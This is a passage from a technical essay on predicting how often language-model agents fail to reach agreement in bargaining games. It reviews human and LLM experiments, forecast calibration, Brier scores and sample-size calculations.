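| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 83.5% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.0% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 86.5% | 0.5% |

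When given a description of the counterpart, three of the four models usually found the exact demand. Claude tended to stop one level short, but it scores 91% if answers one level off also count. All four models can therefore adjust a demand to fit a description of the counterpart, even a convoluted one.

The very low scores for past play mean much less than they seem to, because the researchers generated the records with random variation and then counted only the best reply to the opponent's most common demand as correct. For the opponent whose most common demand is 17, the researchers' formula puts 17 in only about 45% of the record, 16 in about 25% and 15 in about 14%. The "correct" demand of 16 beats only a demand of 17 or more, and would earn about 5.7 on average against an opponent that plays as the record suggests. A demand of 13 would earn about 9.4. A model that read the record perfectly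 and made the most profitable demand would therefore get no credit.

The models also differed in their written reasoning. Across the four games in the study, when the models had only past play to go on, their reasoning described the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice in 66% of DeepSeek's trials but only 6% of Claude's. An agent that treats the record as a fixed habit and one that tries to predict the opponent's reasoning can make different demands after seeing the same 30 numbers, as the two agents that each usually demanded 60 did.

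### People who infer firmness from the rules

In *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining* (Fischer, Güth and colleagues, 2006), students at Humboldt University in Berlin divided a pie of 100. One player made a demand first. With a known probability, the second player saw that demand and could only accept or reject it, as in an ultimatum game. Otherwise, the second player made a demand without seeing the first, and the usual payoff rule applied.

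The probability that the second player would see the first player's demand was 10%, 30%, 70% or 90%, and both players knew it before making their demands. Sixty people played 60 rounds each, always in the same role, with a new random partner and a new probability each round. This design changes how firm the first player is likely to be while keeping the same group of people. When the second player will probably see the demand, the first player can ask for more, since a second player who sees it can only take what is left or lose everything. A second player who doesn't see the demand can still work out that it is probably high.

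| Chance that the demand is seen | First players' average demand | Second players' average demand when they didn't see it | Disagreement when they didn't see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.3 | 49.5 | 6.8% (25 of 369 games) |
| 30% | 50.5 | 49.0 | 5.4% (19 of 354) |
| 70% | 55.7 | 47.8 | 38.1% (51 of 134) |
| 90% | 58.6 | 44.9 | 42.9% (21 of 49) |

Between the lowest and highest probabilities, the first players' average demand rose by 8.3 points while the second players' fell by only 4.6, a slope of about −0.56. The sum of the two averages therefore rose from slightly less than 100 in the first row to 103.5 in the last, and disagreement became six times as common.

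The linear model describes these averages only roughly. The slope is about −0.3 from 10% to 70% and about −1 from 70% to 90%, although the last figure comes from only 49 games. The model describes individuals even less well. Fischer and colleagues looked at each person's median demand at each probability, and for 19 of the 30 second players it was the same at every probability for which they had made a demand. Most of the others switched once, from half of the pie to something lower. An average slope of −0.56 can therefore come from a mixture of people who ignore firmness and people who yield sharply, and it would poorly predict how any one of them behaves.

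Theory predicted much larger responses. Fischer and colleagues chose among the game's many equilibria using *risk dominance*, which favours the equilibrium that is safer to play when a player is unsure what the other will do. With a pie of 100 and a probability w that the second player sees the first player's demand, the first player should demand 100 / (2 − w) and the second should demand the rest. When w is 90%, these demands are 91 and 9. Rejections by second players help explain why no first player got near 91. When second players saw the demand at this probability, they rejected it in 22% of games, and across the experiment the offers they rejected averaged 33. The first players learned from this, and at a 90% probability their demands fell by about 0.11 points per round, or more than 6 points over the session. By the last 20 rounds, 43% of first players had the same median demand at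 every probability, up from 20% in the first 20.

A solo distribution measured early in such an experiment would therefore be out of date by the end. The same could happen with a language-model agent that keeps notes on its past games, but an agent that starts every game in a fresh conversation can't learn this way.

### Demands that depend on the other side's program

DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining covers the most informed agents, whose programs take the other side's program as an input. Before bargaining, each AI can commit to constraints on its program, prepare by thinking or developing new abilities, and open or close *information channels*, through which it learns what the other has committed to. Bargaining begins once each side knows the other's program. The model is qualitative and doesn't predict disagreement rates. It assumes only two agents, fully credible commitments and no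 private information, but it doesn't assume that the agents predict each other correctly.

A program can take into account whether the two sides' first demands would clash, which is one of DiGiovanni's examples. Suppose B's program starts with a demand of 50, checks what A would demand, and, if the total is above 100, lowers its own demand to bring the total down to 100. If A demands 60, B demands 40.

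The solo forecast can be almost completely wrong about such a program. Suppose 80% of B's panel always demands 50 and 20% always demands 60. B's solo distribution is then 50 with probability 0.8 and 40 with probability 0.2. If A always demands 60, the solo forecast is that A and B will disagree in 80% of games. They never disagree, because B always lowers its demand to 40 against A, and the solo distribution doesn't show this adjustment.

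### Why yielding may invite higher demands

Such a program gives the counterpart a reason to demand more. If A can read B's program, A can write its own to demand 70 whenever the other side lowers its demand to avoid a clash. B then gets 30 instead of 40. Waiting to see A's program before choosing one has the same drawback, because A can decide to demand more from anyone who looked first. B may therefore prefer to commit to a demand without looking, and if A reasons the same way, the two may lock in demands that clash.

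One reply is that raising a demand is profitable only if the counterpart is very likely to yield. Suppose B demands 40 if it yields and 50 if it doesn't. A can safely demand 50, or demand 60 and get nothing if B doesn't yield. Demanding 60 earns more on average only if B yields more than 5/6 of the time. So an agent with a vague reputation for yielding may be fairly safe from higher demands, but not if anyone can inspect its program and confirm that it will yield.

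B can also refuse to find out what A demands. DiGiovanni gives a related reason for closing an information channel. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program that she can't yet commit to. Bob might rush to commit to a high demand, but only if he expects this to influence her. She can show him that his commitment won't influence her by closing the channel, but this is risky because Bob may do the same.

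Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, let one player commit in advance to not seeing the other's demand. A player who sees a demand of 90 does best to take the remaining 10, so the first player can profitably demand 90. If the first player knows the demand will stay hidden, demanding 90 is a gamble. *Do people make strategic commitments?*, the published account of the experiment, reports that participants learned to avoid the information, but only after a substantial time. First players in Berlin asked for about 8 points less when the second player was unlikely to see their demand, which is consistent with high demands being riskier when hidden.

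A more precise remedy is for B to yield only to demands that A would also make of a version of B that never yields. If A would demand 60 from that version and also demands 60 from the real B, B lowers its own demand from 50 to 40. If A instead demands 70 because it has noticed that B yields, B stays at 50 and both get nothing. A then gains nothing by demanding more from opponents that yield. The remedy requires B to predict how A would treat a different opponent, which B may be able to do by running A's program but can't do from a label or a short record of past demands. The remedy also doesn't stop A from demanding 70 from everyone, which could benefit A if most of the agents it meets would accept 30.

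## Forecasts against observed play when each side moves once

The most direct way to test a solo forecast is to record it before the two agents play. No published study appears to have done this for language models in a one-shot division game. The closest comparison with people is Li and colleagues' ultimatum experiment, where the recombined rejection rates came within two percentage points of the actual rates in both countries. However, both sets of rates came from the same decisions, so they were bound to be close in large samples, and a real test would need separate data for the forecast and for the games.

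### A fair test

1. Choose the agents, and settle the wording of the prompts and the temperature.
2. Measure each agent's demands against a panel that leaves out the counterpart it will face.
3. Compute the forecast for every pair and record it before any live game.
4. Have each pair play many games, with one move per side, a new conversation each time and separate random seeds.
5. Compare the forecast with the observed disagreement rate, pair by pair.

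The panel must exclude the counterpart because the forecast would otherwise use some of the play it is meant to predict. Suppose A demands 60 from B and 50 from everyone else, and B always demands 45, so A and B disagree every time. If A's panel consists of B and three other agents, a quarter of A's recorded demands are 60 and the forecast is 25%. Without B in the panel, the forecast is 0%, which shows how badly the method does on a counterpart that A hasn't met. A single panel of scripts or outside models avoids this problem for every pair. Otherwise, the experimenter has to recompute A's solo distribution for each counterpart without that counterpart's games.

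Experimenters should record the rules for awkward cases in advance, along with the forecast. If A gives no usable number in 5% of games, counting those games as disagreements instead of dropping them raises a 27% disagreement rate to about 31%. An experimenter who chooses the rule after seeing the results can easily choose the one that favours the forecast.

If the live prompt is identical to the solo prompt and reveals nothing about the counterpart, the forecast can fail only through sampling error, shared seeds or a change in one of the models, so the test checks the software and the arithmetic. To test whether agents make the same demands of everyone, the experimenter must tell them something about the counterpart, such as its name or its past demands. Both versions are worth running, because if the forecast is right in the anonymous games and wrong in the others, the information about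 the counterpart is the likely cause. The reshuffling test can then show whether dependence between the demands contributed to the error.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts are *calibrated* if events with a forecast of 27% happen 27% of the time. If 40 pairs have forecasts close to 27% and each pair plays 50 games, about 540 of the 2,000 games should end in disagreement. If 700 do, forecasts in this range are 8 points too low. The experimenter can repeat the comparison for other ranges, since a method might be accurate for pairs that rarely disagree but not for pairs that often do.

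Forecasts can be well calibrated without distinguishing one pair from another. If half of the pairs always disagree and the other half never do, a forecast of 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which agents to pair.

The *Brier score* penalises both kinds of failure. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a disagreement, 0 for an agreement), averaged over all games, and lower is better. With a forecast of 27%, a game that ends in disagreement scores 0.73² = 0.533 and one that ends in agreement scores 0.27² = 0.073. Forecasting 50% for every game scores 0.25.

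If the true rate is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term comes from the randomness of single games, and no forecast can remove it. The second comes from the forecast's error. If the true rate is 35% and the forecast is 27%, the two terms are 0.2275 and 0.0064. An error of 8 points worsens the score by less than 3%, so a Brier score means little without another predictor's score to compare it with.

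### Two rival predictors

The simplest alternative gives every pair the same forecast, the overall disagreement rate in live games between other pairs. This ignores differences between pairs, which adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to its average score if the true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. Sampling error adds only about 0.003 to the score of a solo forecast made from 50 demands per agent, but any failure of its assumptions adds more. In this example, the solo forecasts are more accurate if their typical error from all causes is below 15 points. Where nearly every agent demands 50 and the pairs hardly differ, the single rate will be difficult to improve on.

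The other rival adds an effect for each agent to the overall disagreement rate, so it forecasts more disagreement the tougher the two agents are. The example below compares the predictors when two agents, one always demanding 40 and the other always demanding 50, each face a counterpart that always demands 50 and another that always demands 60.

| Demands | Actual rate | Overall rate | Overall rate plus agent effects | Solo forecast |
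|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 50 | 0% | 25% | −25% | 0% |
| 40 and 60 | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 50 and 50 | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 50 and 60 | 100% | 25% | 75% | 100% |

Adding percentages works badly here because disagreement depends on the combination of the two sides' demands, and it produces a negative rate. A better version adds the effects to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%. That version can fit this table almost perfectly, so it should be the baseline for judging the solo forecast.

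Both rival predictors are fitted to live games, whereas the solo forecast uses none. For a fair comparison, the experimenter should fit the rivals on some of the pairs and score all three predictors on the rest. If the log-odds model does best, a single toughness number per agent predicts disagreement better than the solo distributions do. If the solo forecast does best, the details of the distributions matter, such as whether an agent demands 50 or 51. If neither does much better than the overall rate, even though some pairs clearly disagree more often than others, the differences probably come from how particular agents treat each other.

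### How large an error the test can detect

With 50 demands from each agent and 50 live games, the standard errors in the running example are 5.5 points for the forecast of 27% and 6.3 points for the observed rate. The standard error of the gap between them is √(5.5² + 6.3²), or about 8.4 points. Even with a perfect method, the gap would be less than about 16 points (1.96 × 8.4) in only 95% of tests, so an observed rate of 40%, which is 13 points above the forecast, would not be enough to reject it. The true gap would have to be about 24 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting that the true rate is higher than the forecast.

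| Solo demands per agent | Live games | Smallest gap that stands out from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 16 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | 13 points |
| 200 | 200 | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 points |

Adding games on only one side soon stops helping, because the noise on the other side remains.

Five live games give almost no information about how often a pair disagrees. If the true rate is 27%, five games have a 21% chance of producing no disagreements and a 13% chance of producing three or more. One disagreement in five games is compatible with any true rate from about 0.5% to 72%.

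Testing many pairs can reveal a general bias in the forecasts even when each pair plays few games. If 20 agents each make 50 solo demands, and all 190 pairs resemble A and B, then 50 live games per pair could detect an average bias of 3.5 points in either direction. With five games per pair, a tenth as many, the smallest detectable bias is 4.4 points. Most of the remaining error comes from the lists of solo demands.

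Even if the average bias is zero, forecasts might be too high for some pairs and too low for others, and detecting those errors takes more games per pair. If the true errors of individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 5 points, the gaps between forecast and observed rates would have a standard deviation of 9.7 points with 50 games per pair, compared with 8.4 from noise alone. With 190 pairs, that difference is probably detectable. With five games per pair, the figures would be 21.2 and 20.6, too close to tell apart.

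Even if every forecast were right, about ten of the 190 pairs would show gaps of more than 16 points by chance, so a large gap for any one pair needs checking with a second round of games.

### Demand games between 16 models

Affonso's cross-play comes close to the live-play half of this test, with five trials planned for each pairing. Most of its 16 models were cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each trial of the demand game had ten rounds, and the prompt included that number from the start.

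Affonso found that the models' mean demands, which ranged from 32% to 51% of the pie, had little to do with how cooperative the models were in other games. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports disagreement rates. For each trial, the analysis extracts the average demand and its standard deviation, but not how often the two demands added up to more than the pie. Disagreement rates can't be worked out from the means, because agents with the same mean demand can disagree at very different rates.

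Anyone can compute the missing rates from the public dataset, using only first rounds so that no demand is a response to an earlier one. If all the planned trials ran, each model made 75 first-round demands against the other 15 models and ten against copies of itself. To forecast any pair, one could leave out the five games between the two models and recombine each model's remaining 80 demands.

Five live games per pair are far too few to judge the forecast for any one pair, but the 120 pairs together played 600 first rounds. At a disagreement rate of about 27%, the estimate of the overall rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

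The forecasts ought to pass this test because the prompts that Affonso describes refer to the counterpart only as another player. In round one, a model therefore can't identify which model it faces or tailor its demand to that model. Passing would show that the calculation works on real demands, but not that it works for agents that recognise each other.

First-round demands may also differ from demands in a one-shot game, since a model that expects nine more rounds has a reason to start generously or to build a reputation for toughness. Gemini 3 Pro, which Affonso tested against fixed strategies, behaved in other games as if the number of remaining rounds mattered. It cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, 54% in the ninth and never in the tenth, when the other side could no longer retaliate.

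Affonso gives 54,560 trials for the cross-play design but only 51,906 for the whole study, so anyone using the data should first count the trials for each pairing. The supplement lists 47,969 trials for the 16 cross-play models and 3,937 for the nine others, which add up to 51,906. The larger figure therefore appears to be a planned total that the study missed by about 12%. The counts per model range from 1,529 for Qwen 3.5 Flash to 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the missing trials may be concentrated in a few models, though part of this variation could come from how the list credits a game between two models.

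The same dataset includes Affonso's commons dilemma, in which each player harvests between 0 and 50 units of a shared resource and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 70. With two players, this is a demand game with a pie of 70 and a limit of 50 on each demand. Its results would show whether models that ask for half of 100 tokens also ask for 35 units of a resource that they could destroy.

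### Why later rounds are different

Results from other games suggest that many models respond strongly to their counterpart's previous move. Affonso measured how often models cooperated after the other side cooperated or defected in the previous round. His figures pool ten cooperation games, only four of which are versions of the *prisoner's dilemma*. In that game, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does.

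| Model | Cooperation after the other side cooperated | Cooperation after the other side defected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

If demands follow the same pattern, a distribution of Gemini 3 Flash's later-round demands would mostly reflect the opponents it had played, while one for GPT-5 Nano might apply to new opponents.

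The table probably overstates how much the models react to each other, because some of the ten games make cooperation more attractive than others. Two models that both cooperate in the games that favor cooperation and both defect in the rest would appear to respond to each other, even if each ignored the other's moves. Separate figures for each game would remove this problem.

It is also unclear which way a demand would move. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by retaliating against a defector, because defecting is the better choice anyway. In the demand game, a player who answers a demand of 70 with another high demand loses whatever it could have had. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) offers one model of how players adjust. If the two demands were incompatible, a player who asked for less than half keeps its next demand about the same, since the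 other side must have caused the clash. If they were compatible, the player raises its demand to claim some of what was left over. A player who starts at 30 would therefore stay near 30 after meeting a demand of 75, but ask for more after meeting a demand of 50. By the second round, its demand depends on its opponent, even though it made the same first demand of both.

Games between copies of a model are an especially misleading guide to how it will play against other models when play continues over several rounds. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports prisoner's dilemma games between a model with 8 billion parameters and three models with at least 32 billion, with ten repetitions per pairing. The larger models always cooperated with their own copies and with each other. Against the small model, each ended up in mutual defection,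 which the paper attributes to the small model defecting and the larger one responding in kind. A forecast based only on the larger models' self-play would have predicted that they would cooperate.

### Whether similar models get on better

Some pairs may do better or worse than the two agents' habits would suggest. Potter and colleagues looked for such differences in their five-round divide-the-dollar games, with at least four games for each pair of models. They gave both models in each pair the same texts and measured the similarity of their internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text). They then predicted each player's total winnings from this similarity and an effect for each model, much like the rival predictor that adds agent effects.

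More similar pairs won more money. Going from no similarity to complete similarity raised predicted winnings by 14% to 30%, depending on which texts the researchers used. The effect remained after they controlled for the difference between the two models' demands. In that analysis, the most similar pairs won about 35 cents more per player over five rounds than the least similar pairs. Splitting every dollar equally would earn each player $2.50.

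This is some evidence that pairs differ in ways that agent effects can't capture, but it doesn't show that the solo forecast would miss those differences. The difference between two demands is a poor measure of whether they are compatible. Two demands of 60 are identical and lead to disagreement, while demands of 60 and 40 differ by 20 points and divide the pie exactly. A solo forecast accounts for compatibility, so it might explain part of what Potter and colleagues attribute to similarity. Adding first-round solo forecasts to their regression would show how much of the similarity effect remains.

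Similarity could also have its effect after the first round, if similar models find the reasoning they are shown between rounds easier to follow and so agree on a split sooner. It would then matter little when each side moves only once. Low winnings don't necessarily mean that the agents disagreed, because they can also result from demands that leave part of the dollar unclaimed.

### Chicken as a game with two demands

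In the game of Chicken, each player chooses to dare or to swerve, and if both dare they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. It resembles a demand game that permits only two demands, such as 70 and 30. Two demands of 70 exceed the pie, and every other combination is an agreement. The forecast becomes a single multiplication:

crash rate = A's dare rate × B's dare rate

Chicken has no equivalent of demanding 50, so crash rates are weak evidence of how often the same models would disagree if they could make the full range of demands. But the game still allows a test of the multiplication, with far more games per pair than Affonso had.

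Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten open-weight models play Chicken and four other games. Each pairing played 300 single-round games at a temperature of 1.0, and the models saw no history. Within the Granite 4.1 family, the 8B model dared in 96% of rounds of Chicken, while the 3B and 30B models never dared. Multiplying the two models' rates gives a forecast of crashes in 0.96 × 0.96 = 92% of games between two copies of the 8B model, and in none of its games against the 3B or 30B model.

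The published results can't confirm the 92%, because the appendix gives each model's average score across its opponents, not the results of particular pairs. The 8B model averaged 69.6 out of 100 in Chicken, against 87.5 for the 3B version and 87.3 for the 30B version. This is consistent with a model that crashes whenever its opponent also dares, but the paper doesn't state the payoffs, so the scores can't be converted into crash rates. Given numbers for the payoffs and all ten dare rates, a forecaster could at least predict every model's average score and compare it with the published one.

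Even with results for each pair, the comparison would be partly circular, because Mammadli and colleagues computed the dare rates from these same games. Each opponent accounts for one ninth of a model's games against the other nine models. A fair forecast for a pair would use each model's dare rate against the other eight models.

The forecast would probably still hold, for the same reason as in Affonso's first rounds. The models apparently had no information about their opponents, so they had no basis for daring more against one than another. The most likely cause of failure is a shared random seed, which would make two copies of the 8B model crash 96% of the time.

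### How many repetitions are needed

Mammadli and colleagues also investigated how many games it takes to compare models reliably. In one analysis, they drew random subsets of the 300 games per pairing and checked how often a subset ranked two models in the same order as the full set did. Twenty games were enough for 95% agreement in Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce. Colonel Blotto, in which players divide their forces among several battlefields, needed 200 because the models all played it in nearly the same way, so no smaller number was enough for all five types of game. This method favors large subsets, since a subset of 200 contains two-thirds of the full set and would agree with it fairly often even if the full set's ranking were wrong.

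The other analysis finds the smallest difference in average score that the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting:

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + (σA² + σB²) / K) / M)

Here M is the number of opponents the two models share, and K is the number of games against each. The terms σA² and σB² measure how much each model's score varies from game to game against the same opponent. The term ω² measures how much the difference between the two models depends on the opponent.

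Playing more games per opponent reduces only the terms divided by K. With eight shared opponents, a game-to-game variance of 0.2 for each model and an ω of 0.1, all on a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest detectable difference is 0.30 with five games per opponent and 0.11 with 150. Getting below 0.10 would require more opponents, however many games each one plays. In the data, the share of differences between models that were detectable stopped rising at around 150 games per pairing, and in some games the differences never became detectable.

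These figures are for averages over several opponents. Games between other pairs don't make the estimate of a single pair's disagreement rate more precise. If a pair's true rate were 27%, 150 live games would typically give a 95% interval from about 20% to 34%.

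## Forecasts against observed play in negotiations with several offers

Forecasting a negotiation with several offers requires knowing each agent's opening demand, how that demand changes from one offer to the next, and the agent's acceptance threshold at each point in the talks.

Suppose agents A and B take turns proposing how to split a pie of 100, for at most five rounds. A opens by demanding 80 and B by demanding 70, and each demands 10 less whenever it proposes again. A accepts any offer of at least 45, and B accepts any offer of at least 40.

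| Round | Proposer | Demand | Left for the other | Other's threshold | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80 | 20 | 40 | Rejects |
| 2 | B | 70 | 30 | 45 | Rejects |
| 3 | A | 70 | 30 | 40 | Rejects |
| 4 | B | 60 | 40 | 45 | Rejects |
| 5 | A | 60 | 40 | 40 | Accepts |

The opening demands total 150, so a forecast that treated them as sealed demands would predict certain disagreement, but A and B reach a deal. The thresholds total 85, so a forecast based on them is correct here. That forecast would be wrong if A lowered its demand by only 5 points at a time, because A would still be demanding 70 in round 5 and the talks would fail.

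The forecast also goes wrong if thresholds change during the talks. Suppose the panel that B faced earlier never offered it less than 35, and B always ended those talks willing to accept 40. A's first two offers are 20 and 30. If B takes each of them as an insult and raises its threshold by 10, it will refuse anything below 60 by round 5. Since A's threshold is 45, the two then total 105, and no split can satisfy both agents. They will disagree 100% of the time, although the forecast was 0%.

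Thresholds can also fall as a deadline approaches. If B refused anything below 60 in round 1, below 50 in round 3 and below 40 in round 5, it would give exactly the replies in the table. An experimenter who had measured only B's threshold in round 1 would have predicted that the agents were certain to disagree.

### Deals that nobody proposed

Negotiations can fail surprisingly often even when the agents' thresholds are compatible. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had Qwen3-Next-80B play all three representatives in a group that had to choose among four plans. One representative requested a plan, another put a single plan to a vote, and all three voted. If anyone voted no, each received a fallback payoff.

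Two of the four plans gave everyone more points than the fallback. In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points, and the second representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first representative instead proposed a plan worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second voted it down.

The voters' thresholds were easy to predict. Voters passed all 37 proposals that beat the fallback for everyone, and in the other 83 cases the representative who stood to lose voted no. From the thresholds alone, one would forecast that all 60 games could end in a deal, but 54 failed. When the proposer's prompt also listed how many representatives would gain from each plan, 29 of 60 failed. The thresholds were the same in both versions, so the difference came from what the proposer chose to offer.

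These failure rates don't apply to ordinary haggling between two agents, where a proposer whose offer fails can usually make another. The study also used the same model in every role, so it didn't test cross-play.

### Replaying games against fixed opponents

In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) make the most detailed attempt to model opponents by their thresholds. They describe the rule-based agent they entered in the GLEE Competition, an online contest in language-based economic games. The agent played against people, language-model agents and programs run by the organisers. In the bargaining games, two players took turns proposing how to divide a pot, which could lose value for either of them with each round of delay.

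Srivastava and Aqlan wanted to know how changes to their agent's rules would affect its results, so they replayed logged games with different rules. In a replay, the opponent repeats the offers it made in the original game and keeps one acceptance threshold throughout. If it refused 30% of the pot and later accepted 40%, its threshold must lie between the two. A statistical model estimates where in that range the threshold lies, using details such as the opponent's type and patience.

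Among the 19,454 opponents that had both accepted and rejected offers, 93.1% behaved consistently with a single threshold. This is weaker evidence for fixed thresholds than it seems. Because accepting an offer ends the game, an opponent contradicts a single threshold only by accepting an offer no higher than one it refused earlier. This can happen only if the opponent's threshold falls and the agent repeats or lowers an offer, but the agent's rules push each new offer above any amount the opponent has refused. Even so, about 1,340 opponents accepted such an offer, so some thresholds do fall.

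Thresholds also varied with the loss from delay. In one setting, the median threshold for an AI opponent was about 51% of the pot when the opponent lost nothing from delay, but 28% when it lost a fifth of the value each round.

Srivastava and Aqlan checked one replay against live games. For 45 hours, one copy of their agent opened every game by offering exactly half and accepted modest offers early, while two other copies kept the existing rules. Each copy played about 8,000 bargaining games.

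| Comparison | Rating points lost by the changed rules |
|---|---|
| Live games | 188 ± 60 |
| Replay of games from August 25–27 | 379 ± 38 |
| Replay of games from August 28–30 | 356 ± 37 |

The rating measures how an agent's payoff ranks among other payoffs in the same role and setting, not how often the agent fails to reach a deal. Eighty points equal one percentile, so the loss was about 2.4 percentiles in live games and 4.5 to 4.7 in the replays. The replays correctly showed a loss, but it was roughly twice as large as in live games.

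Fixed opponents may explain part of the gap. A real opponent that receives a fair first offer may lower its next demand, whereas a replayed one repeats what it said after a different offer. But the changed rules were also compared with a later version of the agent, and the threshold model used in the replays is least reliable for offers close to half, which were central to this change. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the error came from ignoring the opponents' reactions.

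In the replays, three simplified sets of rules ended 20% to 34% of games without a deal, compared with at most 0.15% for the agent's final rules. Once a replayed opponent runs out of logged offers, it concedes at most another 1.7% of the pot and then stops, which probably makes these rates too high. But replayed opponents never walk away, as real ones can, and this pushes the rates down. Nobody tested the simplified rules in live play, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

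Acceptances cluster at exactly half of the pot, just as demands do. In games where the players didn't know each other's patience or the number of rounds, opponents accepted 83% of opening offers of exactly half but only 61% of opening offers of 48%. A smooth distribution of acceptance thresholds can't reproduce this jump. With the threshold spread that Srivastava and Aqlan estimated for games with hidden patience, raising an offer by 2% of the pot would increase the acceptance rate by at most about 8 percentage points, compared with the observed 22. A forecaster should therefore estimate the acceptance rate at exactly half separately.

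### When nearly every negotiation ends in a deal

Some experiments have too few disagreements to test any forecast. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both earned nothing if they failed. Only the buyer knew whether its customers' demand was high or low.

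Liang and Xu's overall agreement rate of 98.9% covers only the 2,160 negotiations in their main self-play experiment, 24 of which failed. In the main experiments with two different models, all 1,920 negotiations ended in a deal. These included games with Gemini 3 Pro, which typically claimed 82% to 92% of the gains in its first offer. If its counterpart opened by asking for at least a fifth, the two demands would have exceeded the total gains, and a forecast based on them would have been certain disagreement.

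A forecaster could score almost perfectly here by predicting a deal every time. The three weakest models accounted for 23 of the 24 self-play failures, but knowing this in advance would have improved the Brier score only to 0.0108, from the 0.0110 earned by forecasting a 1.1% chance of failure for every game.

There is even less to predict in the games between different models, where each combination of buyer and seller played 240 times without a failure. That result is compatible with any true failure rate up to about 1.2%. If one pair failed 0.5% of the time and another 1%, an experimenter would need roughly 4,700 games from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would be easier to make failure more common, for example by allowing fewer rounds or giving each side a better alternative to a deal.

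Agents can also reach a high agreement rate while making mistakes. In 138 of the self-play deals, nearly six times the number of failed negotiations, one side accepted a contract on which it should have expected to lose money, despite instructions to refuse such offers. In most of these cases, the buyer overestimated the contract's revenue. An agent that misjudges an offer's value doesn't apply the threshold in its prompt, so the forecaster has to measure the agent's threshold from its replies.

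Average payoffs from cross-play don't show how often a combination of models fails to reach agreement. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues study negotiations over a set of items that the agents value differently. They treat the choice of language model as a move in a larger game and look for that game's equilibria. This analysis needs the average payoff for each combination of models.

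### How much models adjust during the talks

The available experiments suggest that language models do respond to the other side during the talks, though not always to their own advantage.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the purchase of a car. The contract had ten terms, including the price, the delivery date and the warranty. In some negotiations, the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The researchers also used a language model to read each agent's written reasoning and extract its beliefs about the other side.

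Informed agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly but made little use of this knowledge. On a scale where 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract, informing only the seller raised the buyer's average result by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting much in return.

In negotiations over a sedan, the first price that either side mentioned strongly predicted the final price, while the weight that the buyer and seller placed on price had little effect. An agent's concessions against a panel therefore partly reflect the panel members' opening prices.

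The same experiment gives some disagreement rates, each from 100 negotiations.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | No deal, first experiment | No deal, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13% | 5% |
| Buyer only | 12% | – |
| Seller only | 22% | – |
| Both | 14% | 13% |

The rise in the failure rate from 13% to 22% when only the seller was informed could easily be due to chance. When the second experiment repeated two of the conditions, the rate with neither side informed fell from 13% to 5%, nearly as large a change as the apparent effect of informing the seller. The second experiment also tested a prompt that made informed agents spell out a trade before every offer. The failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, which could also be due to chance.

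Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, studied the path of concessions itself. They ran 100 negotiations over the price of a house for each of four small OpenAI models, with the same model on both sides. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000, so the pie was $10,000. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer in round x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

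Here d is the middle of the curve, b is half of the total movement, a sets how quickly the offers change, and c sets when they change fastest. The steep part of the curve lasts about 1.32 / |a| rounds. In a negotiation of T rounds, the *Concession-Rigidity Index* is the share of the talks outside that steep part:

index = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

An agent whose steep stretch lasts one round out of five scores 0.8, and one that concedes steadily scores close to 0. But elsewhere the paper defines the index as the share of turns in which an agent repeats its offer or refuses to concede. An agent that concedes $5,000 in one round and $100 in every other round never repeats an offer, so it scores 0 under the second definition but high under the first. Because the two definitions can differ this much, the published values are hard to interpret.

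Shah and colleagues also varied each side's bargaining power by changing its alternatives and time pressure. When the prompt described the house and nearby sales, only GPT-4.1-nano was more rigid when strong, with an index of 0.71 compared with 0.54 when weak. Without the description, it was more rigid when weak (0.74) than when strong (0.24).

The description also had a large effect on prices. Without it, GPT-4.1-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six power scenarios, which gave the buyer the whole pie. With it, the median was between $230,000 and $233,800. Adding background information moved at least half of the pie to the seller, while changing who had the stronger position moved much less. A concession path measured with one prompt may therefore not apply to another. These were small models facing copies of themselves, so the results don't show how they would respond to different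 opponents.

### Predicting the next move from a few games

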